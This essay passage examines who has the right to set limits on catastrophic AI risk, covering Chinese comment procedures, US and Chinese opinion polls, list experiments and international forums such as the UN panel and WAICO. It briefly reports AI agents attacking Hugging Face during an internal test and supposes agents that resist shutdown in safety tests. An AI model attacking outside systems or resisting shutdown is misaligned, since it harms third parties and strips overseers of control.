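The public has more time to comment on a national standard. SESEC's *Administrative Measures for National Standards* (2022), a translation of the measures in force since March 2023, describes two rounds of comment. The standards administration first asks for comments on whether to start a project, generally for at least 30 days. Once a draft exists, the public generally has at least 60 days to comment on it. The drafters also publish notes that explain their evidence, tests and how they handled serious disagreements.

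Experts then review the draft at a meeting, and nobody who drafted it may review it. They try to reach consensus, and if they vote, at least three-quarters must agree. The responsible committee, usually TC260 for AI safety standards, submits the final draft for approval with a statement of its responses to the comments it received. This procedure is stronger than the one for ministry rules, although the statement goes to the approving authority and not to the people who commented.

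This procedure applied to GB/T 45654, the standard with pass marks for chatbots, including how often they may refuse harmless questions. It will also apply to the mandatory standard on agent safety. World Trade Organization rules require China to give notice of mandatory standards as well. TC260 discusses catastrophic risk in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which isn't a national standard, so TC260 doesn't have to consult on it.

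### The generative AI measures of 2023

The CAC published its draft measures on generative AI on 11 April 2023 and took comments for 30 days, until 10 May. It issued the final text in July, a three-month turnaround that The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) called unusually quick.

Sun and Zeng compared the two texts in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*. A summary by the law firm Cooley, *China issues measures on generative artificial intelligence services* (2023), adds the change concerning users' identity.

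| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The CAC | The CAC and six other agencies |
| Who must comply | Providers of services to "the public", a term the draft left undefined | Providers of services to the public in mainland China, but not organisations that only develop or use the technology without offering it to the public |
| Training data | Ensure that it is authentic, accurate, objective and diverse | Take "effective measures to improve" its quality |
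| Illegal output | Prevent the model from generating it again within three months | Stop it, remove it and report it |
| Profiling users from their input | Banned | No ban |
| Checking users' real identity | Required | No such duty |
| Penalties in the measures | Fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, suspension or termination | Suspension |

The change to the data duty shows what public comments can do well. Developers train these models on huge amounts of internet text, and none could have guaranteed that all of it was accurate. A rule that no one can follow lets a regulator punish whomever it likes, so the softer wording was arguably also fairer. TC260 later made the requirements more specific in its standard.

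Some changes made the measures stricter. Inspectors may now demand the training data and algorithms themselves, not just the descriptions the draft required. Users as well as providers must now avoid content that incites subversion. But the three-month duty that the CAC dropped probably covered political content too, so removing it slightly relaxed even the rules on that content.

The exemption for in-house use matters most for catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test that involved an unreleased model. A Chinese developer running a similar test would fall outside the 2023 measures as long as it offered no service to the public. The CAC had reason to exempt a factory that uses AI to write manuals, but the same wording also exempts a laboratory testing its most dangerous model.

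### Who caused the changes

Sun and Zeng think the CAC was responding largely to companies and legal experts. They name Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and three other firms, and research institutes linked to the industry ministry. Their evidence includes what these firms and institutes had said publicly about the draft, and they write only that the feedback appears to have played a role. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), lawyers who described the measures for clients, say more firmly that the CAC revised the text "based on public feedback". They may be right, but the feedback they call public could have come from six technology companies.

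Other ministries could also explain the changes. The six agencies that joined the CAC included the economic planning agency and the ministries of science and industry, whose work includes promoting AI. The final text gained three articles that favour business, on subjects such as innovation and shared computing resources. An industry ministry official could have asked for those articles without submitting a public comment.

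The dates don't show who was responsible for the changes. According to Sun and Zeng, the CAC approved the measures internally on 23 May, 13 days after comments closed, and published them 48 days later. If it published the same text it approved in May, the CAC either read the comments very quickly or had already settled the changes through other channels. If the other agencies altered the text during the 48 days, they deserve some of the credit. Companies and ministries probably reinforced each other, since the ministry's research institutes had ties to both.

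There is much less evidence that ordinary citizens influenced the text. Dropping the ban on profiling suited companies that want to use customers' data, and few customers probably asked for the change.

### The rules on human-like AI

On 27 December 2025, the CAC also published draft rules for public comment on chatbots that imitate a human personality and form emotional bonds with users. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* reports heated discussion among people who work on AI in China and commentary from independent media.

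The CAC's 2025 draft exempted companies' in-house use and products aimed at users abroad. In 2023, an exemption for in-house use had appeared only after the comment period. A concession in one consultation can therefore become the starting point for a later one, and people who wanted stricter rules would have had to argue for removing an exemption that companies already had.

Mayer Brown (2026) lists the situations in which the draft required a provider to assess its service and report to the provincial regulator, including when the service reached a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment had to cover how long people use the service, their ages, high-risk uses and the means for a human to take over. Counting users makes sense for emotional dependency, which harms one person at a time, but not for catastrophic misuse.

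Comments closed on 25 January 2026, and Digital Policy Alert dates the final measures to 10 April and their entry into force to 15 July. The CAC had written the draft alone, and the clearest change was that four other agencies joined it in issuing the final measures. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists them as the economic planning agency, the industry ministry, the police ministry and the market regulator. The first three had also issued rules with the CAC in 2023.

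MLex's *China sets rules for companionship AI, balances oversight with innovation* (2026) describes the final framework as "prudent and inclusive", with tiered supervision. The 2023 measures already provided for "tolerant and cautious" supervision by grade, so commenters probably did not have to argue for the principle, although it sounds like a concession to industry.

It is harder to establish who asked for a particular change than it was in 2023, when Sun and Zeng could at least point to companies' public statements. Parents who wanted a lower threshold for assessments and developers who wanted a higher one would both have sent their comments to the same address, and the CAC does not have to publish them. Comparing the two texts can therefore show which side gained, but not whether its comments were the reason.

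### What studies of Chinese consultation have found

*Notice the Comment?* (Balla, Wan and colleagues, 2022) has the largest body of evidence. In 2020 the researchers searched the websites of 26 central ministries and 32 provincial and city governments for draft rules, comments and replies. Only 16 published both the comments, at least in summary, and their responses. Two of these were central ministries, the Ministry of Transport and the People's Bank of China. The CAC was not in the sample.

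The researchers gathered 1,233 consultations from those 16 organisations, all held between 2004 and 2020. The table gives the main results, which are based on fewer consultations where a website lacked the information.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average comment period | 22 days |
| Consultations with seven comments or fewer | More than half |
| Consultations with more than 1,000 comments | 4 |
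| Consultations with a published response | 599 (49%) |
| Responses that took a position and agreed with all or most comments | 72% |
| Responses that took a position and gave reasons | 63% |

These figures probably overstate how responsive the Chinese government is as a whole, because the study covered only the organisations that disclose the most. Even these organisations published no response to half of their consultations, not even a count of the comments. Central ministries took about 42 days longer to respond than local governments, wrote much shorter replies and agreed with comments less often. If the CAC resembles the central ministries, people who comment on AI rules can expect little response.

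An agency's agreement with a comment can also mean very little. One comment on an education reform in Jiangsu province asked the government to "steadily advance" a change to the examination system. The education bureau agreed and promised to "actively and prudently advance" it. The Ministry of Transport gave a more informative reply to comments on river traffic safety. It received 221 comments and planned to adopt 53 of them, or 24%.

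The researchers also analysed 653 individual comments and the replies to them. Officials were less likely to agree with critical comments, but more likely to give reasons in reply. In their model, each step from critical to neutral to favourable multiplied the odds of a reasoned reply by about 0.109. Two steps multiply the odds by about 0.012 (0.109 × 0.109), so a favourable comment had about 99% lower odds of getting reasons than a critical one. However, only about 4% of the comments that addressed the draft were critical, or roughly 22 comments, which is too few to rely on the exact figure.

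Officials were more likely to reject comments that asked for a specific change, and gave them shorter replies. Mentioning professional expertise or personal experience made no measurable difference. If ministries were consulting mainly to learn from people who know the subject, one would expect specific requests and relevant expertise to be received better.

None of this shows whether comments change rules. Balla and colleagues did not compare drafts with final texts, and they warn that friendly responses may be "merely window dressing". They cite one study that did compare them, by the political scientist Yoel Kornreich. He found that after a 2008 online consultation on health care reform, the more people asked for a change to a provision, the more likely the government was to make it. This is evidence of influence, but on a subject that many people had personal experience of and few had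 reason to be afraid to comment on.

*Notice the comment?* (Balla, Wan and colleagues, 2025), the journal version, again found central ministries "relatively unresponsive", although officials in general paid more attention to prominent subjects and to long or critical comments. In a separate article, Balla et al. compared ministries and provinces in 2014 and 2021 and found that consultation had become routine, but they wanted more research before concluding that it offers more than a "veneer of transparency".

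Public comment often changes little in the United States, too. Balla and colleagues note that most studies of American agencies find few major changes between draft and final rules, and that a critic has compared the process to Kabuki theatre. Unlike in China, a dissatisfied commenter can take the agency to court, where it must defend its reasons.

### The internet ID consultation

In the summer of 2024, the Ministry of Public Security and the CAC proposed a national internet ID, which would let people verify their identity through the state instead of giving personal details to every app. The public could comment until 25 August, according to Caixin Global's *Will certification be required to access the internet* (2024).

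The online ID plan had a benefit, since apps collect more personal data than they need. Critics feared that the voluntary ID would become compulsory, letting the state track people across the internet or shut them out of it. Zhao Hong, a law professor at Peking University, argued that the plan would amount to "licensing internet access", as The East is Read's *Beijing's online ID initiative ignites debate* reports. Xinhua answered with an interview in which researchers from state-affiliated think tanks, including one under the police ministry, defended the draft.

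Criticism then began to disappear. ARTICLE 19 (2025), a free-expression group, reports that a law professor at Tsinghua University lost access to her account on the social network Weibo after posting her objections, and that Weibo blocked searches for terms such as "national Internet ID". A Voice of America report on the site of USAGM, the US government's broadcasting agency, found that her post and many other negative comments remained only on foreign platforms. It quotes a Weibo user who complained that the authorities had asked for opinions "while blocking people from expressing their opinions".

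The critics of this censorship include an advocacy group and a broadcaster funded by Beijing's main rival, but a columnist in Hong Kong made much the same complaint in the South China Morning Post's *China's censorship of voices critical of proposed cyberspace ID*. These reports do not prove that either ministry ordered the deletions, because Chinese platforms often remove posts on their own to avoid trouble. However, the CAC co-wrote the draft and regulated the platforms that removed the criticism, so it could have told them not to remove it.

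The censorship was also incomplete. Caixin, a Chinese business publication, reported scholars' worries about privacy, overreach and the plan's weak legal basis. Anyone could still have sent the same objections to the ministries privately, but people lost the chance to read each other's arguments and see how many others agreed. Kornreich found that officials respond to the number of comments, so suppressing the public debate would also make private comments less effective.

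According to ARTICLE 19, more than 80 apps, including WeChat, began trials of the system within days of the draft's release. Trials can reveal faults before a rule is final, but a comment opposing the system altogether has little chance of success once the largest platforms have started using it. The ministries issued the final measures in May 2025, and the system took effect that July, still officially voluntary.

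### Whole-process people's democracy and authoritarian deliberation

The Chinese government considers such consultation democratic under its theory of "whole-process" democracy. Xi Jinping began to use the term in November 2019, on a visit to a Shanghai neighbourhood centre that collects residents' views on draft laws. The government set it out in a December 2021 white paper, *China: Democracy That Works*. Under this theory, people should take part in consultation, decisions, management and oversight as well as elections. Xi argues that a democracy is not real if politicians court voters before an election and ignore them afterwards.

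That is a fair criticism of many democracies, including on AI. Americans who voted in 2024 had no chance to say what probability of catastrophe they would accept. But Chinese citizens directly elect only the lowest levels of the people's congresses, from candidates the Party accepts, and the theory has no rule for when the public's view prevails over the Party's. The procedure for ministry rules requires drafters to follow Party policy but only to consider public comments, so Party policy would prevail if the two conflicted.

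Political scientists describe the same practices as consultative authoritarianism, in which rulers gather information and let people express discontent without giving up power. In a 2011 article, Baogang He and Mark Warren used the term authoritarian deliberation. They distinguished deliberation, which means influencing a decision by giving reasons, from democracy, which means having a share of the power to make it. A government can therefore allow a good deal of deliberation with almost no democracy.

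Their main example comes from Wenling, a coastal city where officials asked representative groups of residents to discuss local budgets and projects such as roads and parks. The officials used Deliberative Polling, a method Meta later used for its forums. They gave priority to the projects residents had chosen, so participants had real influence over spending. Balla and colleagues note the practice did not spread widely. Such deliberation, He and Warren thought, might either strengthen authoritarian rule or gradually lead towards democracy, and the years since have given more support to the first possibility.

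Wenling also shows that the Party can tolerate a public choice when the stakes are local. Residents who preferred a bridge to a school did not threaten national leaders. A national limit on AI risk would affect economic growth, the army and competition with the United States, and officials have been less willing to consult the public on such sensitive subjects.

### What comment can supply without elections or a free press

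Public comment can improve a rule. Officials drafting a standard for AI agents may not know that a test is easy to cheat or that a requirement is technically impossible, and developers who know can tell them. Comment also gives companies notice of coming rules. Both effects improve safety if the rule becomes clearer or harder to evade.

Public comment is a poor way to learn how much risk people accept. Suppose TC260 proposed banning the sale of any agent that resists shutdown in more than one test in 10,000. Developers would have staff to argue that one in 1,000 is more realistic. Most of the people a runaway agent might harm wouldn't know the draft existed, and a consultation that receives seven comments can't represent 1.4 billion people. TC260 might well choose the looser limit and still report that it had consulted the public.

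Well-organised companies also dominate consultations in democracies, but if a limit became ten times looser after industry objected, newspapers there could report it, worried parents could campaign to restore the old limit, and voters could punish the politicians who allowed the change. A Chinese newspaper might report the change, but campaigning against it would be dangerous, and the officials responsible would not face an election. Like the companies' exercises, public comment alone improves the process but does not give whoever writes the rules a mandate.

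Supporters of the Chinese system can argue that a limited hearing is better than none, which is a strong argument against the American companies. A Chinese drafter must publish a draft, wait, and report the objections to a colleague who checks it. If Anthropic had done the same in February 2026, critics would have had 30 days to object to the new condition about competitors before it took effect.

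The CAC could improve its public comment process by publishing the number of comments it receives and adopts, as the Ministry of Transport does. It could also publish the comments on catastrophic risks in full, with its reasons for rejecting any it did not adopt. At present, an engineer who warns the CAC in writing that a limit is too loose has no public proof of the warning. If the CAC ignored the warning and it turned out to be right, the only record might be an email in the agency's files.

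## What people in the United States and China say about who should decide

Opinion polls reach people who would never comment on a draft rule. They can show whether the public believes that whoever sets a risk limit has the right to do so, but not whether that belief is correct. Most Americans distrust the AI companies but do not agree on who should decide instead. People in China report strong confidence in their government, but it is hard to know how many answer sincerely.

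### Whom Americans trust

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a telephone survey of 1,397 American adults, conducted between 19 and 23 March. Asked whether AI development is "being led by people or organizations that represent your interests", 5% said yes, 47% said no, and 46% didn't know enough to say. Among people who felt they knew a great deal about AI, 64% thought its leaders did not represent them, compared with 29% of those who felt they knew hardly anything. People can misjudge their own knowledge, but this suggests that distrust does not come mainly from ignorance.

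Quinnipiac polled again in September, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and 24% had some or a lot. Distrust was already high in July 2023, when 82% of 1,001 voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), although a group that favours caution about AI commissioned that survey.

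Americans have little more faith in their politicians. In a survey of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, 23% said the Democrats would handle AI better, 21% said the Republicans and 39% said neither (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). A Fox News poll at the start of the year found that 63% of voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly.

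Yet most Americans want the government to do more. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 74% thought it was not doing enough to regulate AI. *AI Topline* (2026), an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 people in February and March, put the share at 65% and found that 52% wanted the federal government rather than the states to take the lead. Someone can doubt that an agency will regulate AI well and still think the job belongs to it.

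Rose cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or the industry to set AI guardrails. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July survey of 1,690 adults, found that 89% wanted independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment and 80% would let the federal government block a risky one.

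The word "independent" leaves open who would write the standards, which is the hardest part of the question. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could describe the rules of their planned standards body as independent of any single company, but many respondents would probably object. In the July survey, 43% thought industry-drafted regulations are designed mainly to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they mainly protect the public.

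### How wording changes the answer

Three months earlier, the same polling firm had seemed to find the opposite. When it asked 2,840 voters who should be responsible for AI safety, 43% said companies, 28% said the government and 26% said an independent third party, according to Verasight's *91% of U.S. Voters Want AI Regulated* (2026).

Voters probably didn't lose trust in companies between April and July. "Responsible for safety" can mean having a duty to be careful, and people can think companies have that duty without wanting them to set the rules, just as drivers are responsible for driving safely but don't set the speed limit. In the April survey, 91% also wanted the government to regulate AI to some degree.

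Poll results also depend on the list of possible answers. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a poll of 1,001 registered voters, conducted from 12 to 15 December 2025, that asked who should oversee AI. The technology industry received 28%, state governments 26%, Congress 24% and the president 11%. The three government options together received 61%. It would be accurate to report either that voters preferred the industry to any other option or that most voters preferred government.

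Pollsters get different results on pausing AI for similar reasons. Quinnipiac's September poll offered four positions on pace. El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic news report, gives the full results:

- 30% would stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated.
- 47% would slow development down for the same reason.
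- 14% would keep the current pace.
- 5% would go faster.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) surveyed 2,051 adults two weeks earlier and found that very few wanted AI stopped completely. The two results are compatible because a stop that ends once the systems pass a safety evaluation is much easier to support than a permanent one.

According to Austin's summary, a *Wall Street Journal* poll found that 57% favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction until safeguards exist. If the poll asked about both pauses in a single question, some of the 63% may have been thinking about their electricity bills. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% opposed an AI data centre in their community, and 72% of those opponents gave electricity costs as a reason.

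Many Americans also hold two aims that can conflict. In the CBS survey, most people thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, but most also wanted to slow down. When surveys make people choose, more of them generally choose safety. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, in which 73% thought safe and responsible development mattered more than staying ahead of other countries and 23% thought the opposite.

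Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that most of 2,702 voters surveyed in April chose stricter regulation even when told that it might lose the country its lead. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a similar result among 1,007 likely voters in June. The institute campaigns for caution and chose the alternatives in its poll, so the result would be weak evidence without the other polls.

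### How much risk people would accept

None of these answers gives a probability of catastrophe that people would tolerate. Most survey questions about catastrophe measure how likely people think it is. For example, in an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

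Even estimates of likelihood depend on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Other participants were asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control AI, and their median was 10%, even though this narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one. Mentioning a specific cause evidently made the disaster easier to imagine.

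*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event answered a version of the broader question the researchers had answered. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range. People who attend such an event are likely to be more worried than most. But the organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" and offered ranges to choose from, whereas the researchers had typed in their own numbers. Someone choosing between ranges may take the middle one as the normal answer.

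Psychologists have asked people what levels of risk they find acceptable in other fields. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues had 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, judge 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power. The participants generally considered current risks too high, and they accepted more risk from activities they thought more beneficial. The study was partly a response to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had tried to infer acceptable risk from the risks society already tolerated and who later advised on the nuclear safety goals. It shows that ordinary people can give usable answers, but the group was small and unusually engaged, and it judged mostly familiar things.

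AI is harder to ask about because the same risk can look large or tiny. Take the invented model with a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people. A pollster could describe it in any of these ways:

| Description | Figure |
|---|---|
| Chance of the attack each year | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of at least one attack in 50 years | 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5% |
| Average deaths per year worldwide | 100 |
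| Average yearly risk to one person | 1 in 80 million |

Many people would probably accept one chance in 80 million and reject a 5% chance of mass killing within their lifetime. The pollster also has to decide whether to mention the benefits, who would receive them, and the possibility that a rival will release a similar model anyway. Each choice could change the answers, so a company or ministry that paid for the survey could choose the version that suited it.

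A better survey would randomly assign people different versions of the question. If half of those shown the limit as a yearly figure accepted it, but only a tenth of those shown it as a 50-year figure did, the result would show that people had no settled view of the limit. A deliberative forum would then be a better way to ask them.

### Why stated trust in China is hard to read

In a KPMG study of 17 countries that Axios reported in 2023, 86% of people in China were confident in their government's ability to regulate AI, against 49% in the United States. The interviews took place in autumn 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT and before China had rules on generative AI. In a later Ipsos survey, from 2024, 83% in China and 39% in the United States thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks. In Edelman's 2025 survey, 72% in China and 32% in the United States trusted AI. Neither of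 these two results shows who people think should limit AI. Ipsos also cautions that its Chinese sample is more urban, educated and affluent than the population.

High stated trust is normal in China. *Making the List* reports that 94.6% of Chinese respondents to the 2018 World Values Survey expressed a great deal or quite a lot of trust in the national government. Some presumably do trust it, after decades of rising incomes. Others may fear that someone will record a critical answer, and a direct question can't separate the two groups.

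Researchers use list experiments to get around this fear. They randomly split respondents into two groups. One group sees three harmless statements, and the other sees the same three plus a sensitive one. Respondents report only how many statements they agree with, not which ones. The invented results below use "The government sets strict enough limits on dangerous AI" as the sensitive statement.

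| | Three harmless statements | The same three plus the sensitive one |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total agreements | 1,800 | 2,450 |
| Average per person | 1.80 | 2.45 |

Because people were assigned to the groups at random, both groups should agree with the harmless statements about equally often. The extra 2.45 − 1.80 = 0.65 agreements per person must come from the sensitive statement, so about 65% agree with it. If 90% had agreed when asked directly, roughly 25 percentage points of the stated support would be doubtful.

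The protection fails for anyone who agrees with all four statements or with none, because the total then reveals their answer. Researchers therefore pick harmless statements that few people would accept together, such as preferring evenings at home and preferring evenings out. The method is also imprecise. If individual totals typically differ from the average by about 0.8, the 65% estimate has a margin of error of about 7 points, compared with about 2 points if all 2,000 people were asked directly.

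Carter, Carter and Schick ran list experiments on support for the Communist Party in two online surveys, in June and November 2020. Each survey had about 2,000 participants, recruited to match the Chinese census on age, gender, income and province.

| Statement | Agreed when asked directly, June 2020 | Estimate from the list experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Supports Xi Jinping's leadership | 94% | 65–70% |
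| The government works for the people | 91% | About 65% |
| China's system of government is best | 86% | Just over 50% |

Support was roughly 25 to 35 points lower in list experiments, which let people hide their answers, than in direct questions. The true figures may be lower still, because some participants may have worried that the authorities were monitoring the survey. Ethnic minorities appeared more supportive than the Han majority when asked directly, but in the list experiments support for Xi was about 20 points higher among Han participants.

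Other list experiments have found smaller gaps. Hickel's *Support for government in China* collects several, in which national trust or support ranges from 62% to 77%. An early one, by Wenfang Tang, found a gap of only 4 points, but it used in-person interviews. Interviewers in such surveys have seen respondents count statements on their fingers, which reveals what the method is supposed to hide. Even the low estimates mostly show majority support for the government, so fear explains only part of the high figures.

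Subtracting 25 points from KPMG's 86% would not give the real level of trust in Chinese AI regulation, because people may feel freer to criticise a chatbot rule than to criticise Xi, which would make the gap smaller. Honest answers also depend on what people have been able to read. When platforms deleted criticism of the national internet ID, they removed arguments that might have changed some readers' minds, and a list experiment cannot correct for that.

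American answers have a different weakness, because people's trust in "the government" partly reflects their trust in the party that runs it. In Quinnipiac's March poll, with a Republican president in office, 88% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. A change of president could narrow or reverse that gap even if the rules stayed the same.

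### Belief, demand and consent

American polls by pollsters with different methods and sponsors are strong evidence that most people do not believe AI companies should be trusted to manage the danger alone, and that large majorities want binding rules. A company therefore can't plausibly claim that the public has accepted it as the judge of catastrophic risk. The Chinese evidence shows that the government has real support, but not that people endorse how it handles AI.

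Neither set of polls can establish consent to a particular limit. Even if 60% of a well-run sample accepted the 1-in-1,000 risk in return for faster medical research, the other 40% would bear the same risk after refusing it, and no respondent would have authorised anything by answering a survey question. Opinions also shift faster than a safety limit should. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026.

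Polls are therefore more useful for rejecting a risk limit than for approving one. If most people in a careful survey rejected a draft limit under every fair description of it, its author would have a strong reason to tighten it. If most people accepted it, the author would have a weaker reason to adopt it, because the minority's refusals would still count.

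## Claims to decide for people in other countries

American and Chinese opinion polls leave out more than six billion people in other countries. People in Lagos or São Paulo would face much the same danger from an engineered pathogen as people in Chicago or Chengdu. So even a legislature that set a risk limit exactly as its own voters wished would also be deciding how much danger foreigners must bear.

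### What a national limit leaves out

The hypothetical model with 100 expected deaths a year shows the problem. The table is based on the assumption that an attack would kill people in each country in proportion to its population.

| Where the victims live | Population | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 340 million | About 4 |
| China | 1.4 billion | About 18 |
| Everywhere else | 6.26 billion | About 78 |

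Suppose the model would also save 10 American lives a year through faster medical research, and none abroad. A regulator who counted only Americans would approve it, because the 10 American lives saved outnumber the 4 American deaths. A regulator who counted everyone would weigh 100 deaths against 10 lives saved. American voters might support the approval unanimously after a fair debate, but nobody counted in the other two rows of the table would have taken part.

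Counting foreigners doesn't always favour a stricter limit. If the research saved lives at the same rate everywhere, it would save about 235 people a year, and the world would gain from the release. A regulator who blocked the model would then also be deciding for foreigners, by denying them that benefit.

International law already supports part of this argument. In 1941 arbitrators held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter in British Columbia that had damaged land in Washington State. Governments have since widely accepted a duty to take care that activities on their territory do not seriously harm other countries. But that duty does not set a figure for acceptable risk, and governments mostly invoke it after the damage has happened.

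### Acting for humanity

Some developers claim to act for people outside their own country. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must act in another person's interest. A trust's beneficiaries can demand accounts and ask a court to remove the trustee, but the world's eight billion people have no such power over OpenAI.

OpenAI's definition of severe harm does not distinguish between American and foreign victims, which is better than a regulator that counts only harm to its own citizens. But a promise to consider people's interests doesn't give them a say in how the company weighs those interests.

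In February 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the AI Impact Summit in Delhi that a few countries should not decide AI's future, and that it should not be "left to the whims of a few billionaires". In a Daily Maverick column, the South African professor Steven Boykey Sidley quotes Guterres and the American campaigner Tristan Harris, who said that "six people are determining the future for eight billion people without their consent". Harris also claimed that leaders of the top laboratories privately accept a 20% chance of human extinction. Nobody outside those conversations can check that claim, but the objection about consent would still apply if the chance were much lower.

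Sidley wants a public vote, though he admits he doesn't know what the question would be. A risk threshold would give voters something definite to decide. For South Africans, the harder problem is that OpenAI would have no duty to obey a South African referendum.

The Chinese government puts its claim more modestly. According to ETV Bharat, a foreign ministry spokesperson said in September 2026 that "No single country or enterprise can develop effective solutions on its own" and that the UN should have the main role. This is a claim about what would work, and a government can admit that it needs other countries' help without accepting that their citizens should have a say in its rules.

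China's rules largely apply only within its borders. The 2023 measures on generative AI, for example, don't apply to a Chinese chatbot offered only abroad. Geopolitechs predicted in 2025 that the CAC would keep to its domestic system and leave a new international organisation to represent China and its allies abroad. If so, foreigners might gain a seat in that organisation but no influence over the CAC.

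### The United Nations panel and dialogue

The forums that claim a broader right to decide differ greatly in membership, and none had set a limit on catastrophic risk by the end of 2026.

| Forum | Who takes part | Who is absent | Could it set a risk limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN dialogue and scientific panel | All UN member states may join the dialogue, and 40 experts sit on the panel | No state, though the United States opposed the panel | No, it can only discuss or inform one |
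| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 states, including China, Russia, Brazil and Indonesia | The United States and the rest of the G7, and the EU countries | No, its founders promise not to constrain members unnecessarily |
| US-China dialogue | Two governments | Countries with about 78% of the world's people | Yes, if both leaders wanted one |

The UN General Assembly set the terms for its two AI bodies in August 2025, in resolution 79/325. Members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI serve as individuals, and no more than two may share a nationality. They summarise research on AI's risks and benefits each year but do not recommend policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments, companies and other groups together for up to two days a year. The General Assembly scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the next for New York in 2027. The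 co-chairs write a non-binding summary of the discussion. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI.

A major advantage of UN forums is that they include countries that other forums leave out. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a UN advisory body examined seven AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that seven rich democracies belonged to all of them, while 118 countries belonged to none.

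However, a government can be included without its people having a say. Many UN members don't hold free elections, and Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote in the General Assembly as India, with more than 1.4 billion.

The General Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. American diplomats objected that the UN was exceeding its mandate. The panel could still inform a risk limit by publishing estimates not written by a developer or a ministry. It could not choose the limit, and the General Assembly could only recommend one. A binding limit would need a treaty or a decision by the Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto.

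### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, 10 African countries and 12 Asian countries as signatories. *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (Fudan University, 2026) records that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later.

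Xi Jinping presented WAICO as a response to the call of the Global South, a term for the world's poorer and formerly colonised countries. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes Guterres at the same event: "Every nation needs a seat at the table." The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* notes that no G7 or EU country had joined, but warns against dismissing it as theatre. China, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil and Russia alone have about 2.3 billion people, more than a quarter of the world's population.

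The organisation was still being set up at the end of 2026. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Beijing Daily. Three days later, the foreign ministry said that the organisation had 38 founding members and that China was the first to ratify, according to Yicai, a Chinese business outlet. Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November, according to the broadcaster Vesti. The Russian business site Klerk.ru reports that the agreement took effect on 26 November, though that may only be the date of Russia's own decree.

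WAICO's planned work explains why it can't set a risk limit. Xinhua's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026) lists providing training and technical help to developing countries, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN's role in governance. The same report describes WAICO as a platform for exchange that will not unnecessarily constrain members' AI development. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists promoting safe and ethical AI among WAICO's objectives, but a government could share that aim and still refuse any limit.

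At WAICO's first meeting, in Beijing, Iranian officials proposed a department for AI ethics, according to the Tehran Times article *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. They also complained that restrictions on technology widen the gap between countries. One blamed American and Israeli military AI for the deaths of 168 pupils at a school in Minab, although the newspaper gives no evidence of what part AI played.

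Iran's complaint about access reflects a wider difference in priorities. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, says that India and many countries of the Global South judge AI governance by who can use frontier models and on what terms. A world body that represented everyone might therefore accept more risk than Americans would like in return for cheaper access.

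### The US-China dialogue

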